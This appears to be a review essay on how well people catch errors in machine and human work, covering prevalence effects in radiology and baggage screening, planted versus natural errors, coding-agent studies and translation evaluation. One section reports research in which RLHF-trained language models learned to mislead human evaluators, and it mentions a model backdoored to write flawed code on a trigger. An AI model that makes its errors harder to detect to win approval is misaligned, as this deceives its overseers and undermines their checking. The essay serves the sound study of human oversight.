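Forcing judges to choose an answer also hides their doubt. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges in their two-turn study a stronger incentive to abstain, the share of wrong answers after arguments and rebuttals fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, while abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%. Khan and colleagues found that keeping only judgements made with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Someone checking a single answer could also set aside uncertain cases, but judges in these experiments could express doubt only about which of two answers was right, and nobody asked them whether a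 machine's answer, on its own, looked wrong.

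## What happens when the machine is rarely wrong?

People usually catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Radiologists at one hospital missed 30% of the cancers that researchers added to their routine screening work. Radiologists from the same group missed only 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory session where half of the cases showed cancer. Some of this difference is sensible, because someone who knows that errors are rare should want more evidence before reporting one. But most detection experiments make errors common. Michael and colleagues' consultants were wrong half of the time, and Friedman and colleagues planted errors in seven of 15 answers.

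### Why experiments contain so many errors

The usual reason for including many errors in an experiment is statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose a checker reads 100 outputs and catches 80% of the wrong ones. The margin of error on that 80% is about 11 points if 50 outputs are wrong, but about 25 points if only ten are. To get back to 11 points, the checker would have to read 500 outputs if 10% were wrong, or 5,000 if 1% were. Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes researchers who found no sign that radiologists' expectations affected their accuracy. They concluded that experimenters could aim for "the highest statistical power per unit observer effort".

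The practice continues in research on AI. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, asked three general-purpose models whether the tubes and catheters in 4,813 chest X-rays were in the right place. Breathing tubes were misplaced in only 0.8% of the images that contained one (10 of 1,276), and feeding tubes in 3.0%. To compare the models with people, the researchers built an enriched test set of 377 images that included every misplaced breathing or feeding tube but only some of the correctly placed ones.

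Two radiologists read the set without seeing the models' answers, so they were not checking the AI. They scored higher than the models in all 42 comparisons. Enriching the set with misplaced tubes may have helped them a little. Both had co-written the study and presumably knew that misplaced tubes were common in the set, which would make them readier to report one. The models processed each image separately, so they could not adjust to how common misplaced tubes were. But the models were close to chance at judging tube position, so enrichment is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

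### The best cut-off depends on the error rate

Signal detection theory predicts how an ideal checker would respond to rarer errors. Let p be the base rate of errors, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally costly. The checker should then flag an output whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. That is the case when p times the likelihood of the evidence if the output is wrong exceeds 1 − p times its likelihood if the output is right. At the best cut-off the two products are equal, so the ratio of the likelihoods, β, is (1 − p)/p. Since β is also e raised to the power c × d′, the best criterion is

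c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c). For a checker with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half of the outputs are wrong and ln(9)/2, or 1.10, when a tenth are wrong. The last column of the table is for a checker who keeps the criterion at 0 whatever the error rate.

| Outputs that are wrong | Best c | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Flags that are correct if c stays at 0 |
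|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% | 5% |

The ideal checker catches 84% of the errors in a typical experiment but fewer than half when the machine is right 90% of the time, even though the checker's ability is unchanged. Someone who kept the cut-off from the typical experiment would still catch 84%, but nearly two-thirds of their flags would be false alarms. Their overall accuracy would be 84%, compared with 93% for the ideal checker and 90% for someone who accepted everything without reading it.

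The best criterion depends heavily on the assumption that misses and false alarms are equally harmful. If a miss is more harmful, the checker should multiply (1 − p)/p by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss before taking the logarithm. With a tenth of the outputs wrong and misses nine times as harmful, the two factors cancel and the best criterion is back at 0. A low hit rate may therefore be reasonable for someone checking film recommendations but a serious failing for someone checking drug doses.

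### Rare targets in visual search

Much of the evidence on how people respond to rarity comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage. The target in these tasks corresponds to a wrong output from the machine. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Very common targets also change how people respond. In a later baggage experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2010), *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms increased when 98% of the bags contained a target.

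Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were keypress errors. Someone who has pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row may press it again just as they notice the tool. Their 20 participants searched for a tool among 3 to 18 objects, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Trials with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
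|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Participants with the key corrected most of their misses on rare targets, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. They seldom used the key to withdraw a false alarm. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed the rare targets but responded too quickly, and that it "might be safe" for experimenters to show targets more often than they occur in real life.

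Wolfe and his co-workers had evidence against the idea that people miss rare targets because repeating an answer makes them hasty. Miss rates stayed fairly high when people got "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and people did not rush their "present" answers when 98% of bags contained a target. The correction experiment was also small, with ten people in each group, and misses still rose from 4% to 10% when tools became less common, so it is hard to rule out a prevalence effect on that basis.

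Miss rates alone don't show why misses increased. For the group without a correction key, the published hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c (the response criterion) rises from 0.59 to 0.98 to 1.37. (These and the section's other conversions are new calculations.) This pattern fits a pure criterion shift, but a habit of pressing "absent" would also reduce both hits and false alarms. The stability of d′ is also partly luck, because the group made only about 17 false alarms in the whole experiment.

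Slips of the hand are a less likely explanation when people check documents or medical images, because they spend much longer on each item. The average response in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds.

Detection may depend on how rare a particular kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items. If checking a machine works the same way, people could become good at catching its common mistakes and still miss the unusual ones.

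### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the prevalence effect explained misses in radiology, because radiologists read slowly. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not, all under fictitious names, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Each test case went to one radiologist, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

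| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, because at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them, and all six found seven of them. The criterion c rose as expected, but only by 0.44. The formula for an ideal checker with a d′ of 1.79 gives a rise of about 2.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The radiologists' d′ also seems to have been lower in the clinic, but with only 50 readings of cancer there, this could easily be chance.

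The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, no patient would be called back unnecessarily, so the readers were freer to flag cases, and this alone might explain some of the shift. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists did better in the clinic, so clinical work does not always lower performance. A cleaner comparison would have varied prevalence within one setting, but radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a realistic laboratory test would require thousands of normal cases. Because of how the cases were selected, 30% is also not the hospital's usual miss rate, as the researchers point out in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs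 and Breast Cancers*.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of abnormalities in sets of chest X-rays from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates an abnormal case as more suspicious than a normal one. Like d′, this measure is meant to be independent of the reader's cut-off for calling a case abnormal, so it could stay the same even if readers had started missing many more abnormalities.

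Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, later reanalysed the 14 readers' confidence ratings to look for such a change. According to Evans and colleagues, the ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shifted criterion. Gur's results are therefore compatible with the mammography results. When disease is rare, radiologists can rank cases by suspicion just as well and still report fewer of the suspicious ones.

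Telling radiologists how common abnormalities are may not be enough to produce the prevalence effect. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and usually told them something different each time about how many were abnormal. What they were told had no significant effect on the ROC results, although it did affect their eye movements. However, the stated numbers ranged from nine to 22, so even the lowest implied a prevalence of 30%, far above that of cancer in screening.

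### Cut-offs, early stopping and attention

A shift in the criterion is one of three explanations for the prevalence effect. People may also stop looking sooner, since a long search is seldom worthwhile when there is usually nothing to find, or their attention may drift during a long run of uneventful cases. A stricter criterion leaves d′ unchanged, but stopping early or losing attention should reduce it, because the person has less evidence to work with. Early stopping should also shorten the time people spend on cases they pass as clear.

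Several of these processes may operate at once. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they end searches sooner when no target is present. This pattern suggests both a stricter criterion and earlier stopping. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to inattention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials.

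If attention fades, performance should get worse over a session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for this decline in six earlier radiology studies, combined into five datasets. All the studies used enriched test sets in which at least 41% of cases were abnormal. The table gives the estimated change over a session in percentage points.

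| Cases read in a session | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | −27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | −3 |

Readers became less inclined to report abnormalities over the three longest sessions, but only one of the two rates changed significantly in each. In the shortest sessions they improved on both measures, perhaps because they were warming up. Neither change was significant over 50 mammograms.

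The CT result is the one most likely to reflect lost attention. Readers had limited time for each case and could not control how fast the images scrolled, so they had less opportunity to end a search early. Hits also fell sharply while false alarms hardly fell, which suggests a lower d′, although a stricter criterion can produce the same pattern when false alarms are already rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues urge caution because none of the studies was designed to answer this question. They expect the changes to be larger in clinical work, where disease is rarer, unless readers were adapting to the test.

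The changes were much smaller in Norway's breast-screening programme. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated performance at different positions in a batch, meaning a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more, and adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists.

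| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median reading time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 35 seconds | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 27 seconds | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 23 seconds | 2.82 | 0.33 |

The radiologists' d′ barely changed over 140 mammograms, while their criterion became slightly stricter. They also read faster, but Backmann and colleagues estimated that reading time accounted for only 17% of the effect of position on cancer detection. These results favour a shifted criterion over early stopping or fading attention, at least for experts who can take a break when they like. The hit rates are probably too high at every position, because the study counted only cancers flagged by at least one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram.

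The researchers left the first three readings of each batch out of these estimates. Cancer was nearly twice as common in those readings as in readings late in a batch, apparently because radiologists sometimes started with cases that colleagues had told them were suspicious. Including those readings would have made the decline look steeper. The raw hit rate fell from 93.2% for the first three readings to 83.7% after the 66th.

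Attempts to counter the prevalence effect have had limited success. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, also increased false alarms, as a more lenient criterion would. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had more success by scattering known targets through the session, but these mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. An employer could similarly slip known errors into a checker's work, though the checker might not get much better at spotting other kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases in breast screening did not catch more cancers than having a second person read every mammogram.

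### When people expect the machine to be right

Someone checking a machine has a further reason to look less closely, because the machine has already done the task. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If half of the outputs are wrong, the checker finds an error every five minutes on average. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes more than four hours. A busy person may reasonably decide to spend that time on something else. Automation researchers call the resulting lack of monitoring "complacency".

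*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Participants operated a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. They had to correct the faults it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. People with the constant system missed far more of its failures. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught most failures with either system.

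This suggests that the participants could see the failures but were attending to their other duties. Experiments in which checking is the only task may therefore overestimate how well people detect errors when they check AI output alongside other work. But the study mainly compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't show how much detection would fall if errors went from common to rare.

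*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate, but measured people's willingness to use an AI tool instead of their ability to catch its mistakes. In the experiment, 577 people saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the diagram they wanted.

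Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about the average payout, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their bids fell by six cents rather than 20. Some of the difference may come from caution, or from doubt about their ability to write a good prompt. Still, if people's expectations respond this weakly to a tool's record, someone who sees it fail half the time in an experiment may not be much more suspicious than someone who sees it fail once in ten attempts.

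## Do planted errors stand in for the errors machines really make?

Planted errors are useful for comparing checkers and finding where a check goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how many of a machine's own errors people would catch. How well people score depends heavily on which errors the experimenters plant. In a recent study of people working with a coding agent, nine of 12 fixed one planted defect and only one of 12 fixed another, a difference that did not appear in the pilot tests.

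Experimenters plant errors so that they can score each trial. Because they know where the error is, they can tell whether a participant found it or complained about something else. They can also show every participant the same error. With natural errors, which the machine made unprompted, the experimenters may overlook some themselves. A participant who also misses such an error is then recorded as correctly accepting the output, and one who notices it is recorded as raising a false alarm.

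### Errors someone thought of and errors someone caught

Researchers can plant only the errors they think of. The wrong names, numbers and dates planted in the chatbot answers described earlier are easy to think of and easy to score. A model's own mistakes may be stranger, such as a sound answer to a slightly different question. Natural errors are also an incomplete sample, because they usually get into a dataset only after somebody has noticed them, which leaves out errors that fool everyone.

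Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Fifty are obvious, and any reviewer catches them 80% of the time. The other 50 are subtle, and any reviewer catches them 20% of the time. The true detection rate is therefore 50%. One reviewer goes through the model's work and finds 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and these 50 become the test set. An equally able reviewer who takes the test will catch 32 of the obvious errors and 2 of the subtle ones, for a score of 68%.

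Researchers can also lower the score by keeping only errors that a reviewer missed at least once in three independent attempts. Nearly all of the subtle errors would qualify, but only about half of the obvious ones. The score would then be about 40%, with the same model and equally able reviewers.

### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used both planted errors and errors a model had really made. They were training "critics" at OpenAI, language models that comment on faults in code. For the planted bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle faults into Python code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each fault as though they had found it in a code review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this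 rule but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The natural bugs came from code in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had given a low score and in which the contractor had pointed out a clear fault.

Reviewers came from the same pool of contractors and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. Other contractors then rated their written reviews. Reviews of code with natural bugs were more likely to cover every serious problem, and the planted bugs were also more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues point out that the natural bugs had been "already caught by a person once". Artificial errors are therefore not always easier to find than natural ones.

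The source of the bugs also affected how human reviews compared with the models'. Raters preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, but 63% of the time when they were natural. One likely reason is that CriticGPT, the trained critic, was trained mostly on planted bugs. One version of it improved on ordinary ChatGPT more for planted bugs than for natural ones, and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. People who practise on planted errors might specialise in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

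Raters agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to. They agreed most on whether a review mentioned a particular bug, and less on whether it was complete or full of trivial complaints. When choosing the better of two reviews, they often disagreed about badly rated code taken straight from the training data, and agreed significantly more about code with planted bugs. But they had a written description of each planted bug and none for the other code. The descriptions could explain the higher agreement, in which case raters would agree just as much about natural bugs that were described as well.

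Without a reference, raters may not be judging the same thing. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several chatbots' own answers over three rounds. The evaluators frequently confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers.

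McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that nobody had caught. They ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Contractors then reviewed the answers the critic had flagged, with its comments, and in 24% of them found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without a critic, contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and critics sometimes report faults that don't exist, which a reviewer might believe. Still, a test set of errors that people had caught would probably leave out many real ones.

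Researchers can partly escape this trade-off with code, because automatic tests can expose natural errors that no person has noticed. In a side experiment, McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and comments from an early critic did not help them significantly. The critics' success with planted bugs did not carry over to these natural ones, but the task had also changed from writing a review to choosing between two programs.

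### Six planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used only planted errors. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, a blatant defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

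Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks.

| What the code should do | Planted defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
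| Give each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With a dozen people per task, each rate is uncertain. The true figure could be as high as 38% for the hardest defect and as low as 43% for the easiest. But the choice of defects clearly matters. The overall rate would have been 22% with only the three hardest defects and 57% with only the three easiest. The study doesn't show which set is more like the mistakes that coding agents make.

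Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Python skill seemed to help, since the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

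Resolving a defect takes more than detecting it, and the planted errors were especially useful for studying this. Dissanayake and colleagues knew exactly what would expose each defect, so they could see where each attempt had failed. In the billing task, for example, entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero. Running the supplied example again may not expose it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

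In six of the 71 cases, participants relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23 they added only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work, and in five they tested for a plausible but different fault. They produced evidence of the actual defect in 35 cases. In five of these they did not realise what the evidence meant, in four they noticed the defect but failed to fix it, and in 26 they resolved it. They resolved two more defects by other routes, so they detected at least 32 of the 71, or 45%. The researchers could not have distinguished a person who never tested a refund from one who misread the result if the defect had been a natural one that nobody knew about.

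Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had turned out, and one said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". They were no more likely than before to do additional checks, but their checks were better targeted. They may have become better at checking, or they may have worked out that the experimenters were hiding things. These rates count only resolved defects, so they do not show whether participants also became more suspicious of correct code.

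Two-thirds of the tasks had a defect, and half of those defects were obvious, so participants might catch a smaller share of errors at work if errors are rarer there. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, but the 11 cases came from six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the short-lived effect as suggestive rather than conclusive.

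### Errors shaped by human approval

Someone who plants an error has to guess what a checker will overlook, whereas a model trained on human approval can learn this by trial and error. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The first model can raise its predicted ratings by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to notice.

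In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to catch. They used programming problems with automatic tests and questions from QuALITY, the collection of long passages used in the debate experiments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

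The training used two reward models for the questions. For the programs, the reward came from a simple automatic test meant to imitate human checking.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
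| Programs, simple automatic tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The hit rate for programs therefore fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their faulty programs were more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators' overall approval rose by only 6 to 14 percentage points, so they had not simply become readier to accept everything. They also seem to have tried just as hard, using the full three minutes on the questions and slightly longer on the programs than before.

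Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between deliberate and unplanned errors when they tested an automatic method for detecting bad code from a model's internal activity. The method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these errors came from realistic training. They report that the reward models never saw the stories the questions were about. The model being trained saw such short extracts that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and mainly had to learn to sound convincing.

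Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training for approval can give a model an incentive to mislead.

The original experiment still shows that people can become much worse at catching a machine's errors while the machine's accuracy stays about the same, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Nobody planted these errors by hand, but the training may have made them about as artificial as planted ones. The result also shows a limit of any fixed set of planted errors, because checkers could keep the same score on that set while the machine's own errors became harder to see.

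### Planted threats in airport baggage

Employers can test how well their staff detect errors by planting some in live work. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer, or screener, reports the item. If the screener reports it, they learn immediately that it was fictional and examine the bag again without it.

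Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. Fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers examined how many tests it takes to measure a screener's hit rate reliably. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in hit rates that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%.

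A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a longer test:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, r₂ is that of the longer one, and k is how many times longer it is. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a k of about 3.9, or 386 tests. With threats in 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to examine about 13,300 bags to take that many tests. If an office planted errors in AI-written reports at the same rate, each checker would have to read as many reports.

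Hit rates on fictional threats also predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which hired testers tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Earlier research had found a correlation in one dataset and none in another. The new result is good evidence that planted images can identify stronger and weaker screeners, but it does not show that screeners catch the same percentage of fictional and real threats. The covert items were also planted, so the study cannot show how screeners would do against a smuggler using a method the testers had not thought of.

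Some projected images don't look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) describes threats that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle among neatly packed belongings. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images contained such flaws. Screeners might therefore detect signs of planting that a real threat would not have. A planted error in a report could be recognizable in the same way, for example through a change in style.

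The airport's test records did not include false alarms, so a screener could get a better score just by reporting more bags. Buser and colleagues note that systems that show stored images of whole bags can include harmless bags, which lets them measure false alarms too. An employer testing people who check AI output would likewise need to include some outputs known to be correct.

Even an accurate score on planted errors is not enough to estimate how many natural errors remain. Suppose someone checking AI-written reports finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checker has found 80% of them and ten remain. If the checker catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the checker has found 40% of them and 60 remain.

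## How do context, time and expertise change what people catch?

People generally catch more errors when they can see the surrounding text, know the subject and have time to look. On one set of English–Russian translations, annotators who spent a median of 34 seconds on a passage marked 0.65 errors per passage, while professional linguists who spent over six minutes marked 4.66. It is harder to say how many of the additional marks were correct, because there is no definitive list of errors in a translation to check them against. A longer list can therefore reflect better detection, a stricter standard or both.

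### One sentence or the whole article

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters' scores for the machine and for professional translators did not differ significantly. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time without seeing the rest of the article.

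*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the same human and machine translations under different conditions. Professional translators compared the two versions side by side, either as single sentences or as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese source and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Another saw only the English and chose the better English. Both groups could call a tie. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words of one version in some pairs, and excluded one translator who did poorly on these.

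| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Better English | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Better English | Article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Even professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Hassan's result. When they judged the meaning of whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. They preferred the quality of the English in the human translation whether they read single sentences or whole articles.

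Some errors are visible only to raters who see the whole article. In one six-sentence story, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice that the name changes, so their d′ for this error is zero, however skilled they are. Läubli and colleagues also found that the human translator had chosen better connecting words between sentences, and suggest that seeing the whole article can reveal when a machine has picked the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word.

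An article also contains more evidence than a single sentence. The articles averaged about eight sentences, and a small difference in quality is easier to see when it recurs. Someone who prefers the human version of a single sentence 62% of the time, and who combines eight independent impressions like that, would prefer the human version of the article about 80% of the time. (This and the section's other conversions are new calculations.) For the quality of the English, the actual figure was 69%, so errors that only an article reveals aren't needed to explain that result. Such errors are a better explanation for the result on meaning, because raters of single sentences had leaned slightly towards the machine and more of the same evidence should have strengthened that lean.

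Because the raters chose between two versions, the change in judgments of meaning looks like a change in sensitivity. The study can't confirm this, because nobody had established which translation was better. Läubli and colleagues say they assumed it was the human one. Their raters also agreed only weakly with one another.

### Professionals and crowds

Läubli and colleagues changed both the raters and the amount of text, so their study does not isolate the effect of expertise. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, where crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, with the full document available to both. The translations came from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest to rank translation systems. The table gives average scores for English-to-German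 translations.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals scored the best human translation only 0.15 points lower than the crowd did, but they scored the machine translations at least 1.16 points lower. Stricter scoring alone should have lowered all the scores by a similar amount, so the difference suggests that the professionals saw faults the crowd had missed, which would be a difference in sensitivity. But average scores aren't enough to calculate d′, and stricter scoring could produce part of the same pattern if the best human translation had few faults.

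Raters can also mistake a correct translation for a poor one. Linguists reworded a correct translation as freely as they could. Crowd workers ranked it below the best machine translation, and the contest's original raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. Professionals ranked it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to compare with the source. In signal detection terms, such raters raise false alarms on free but correct wording as well as missing real errors.

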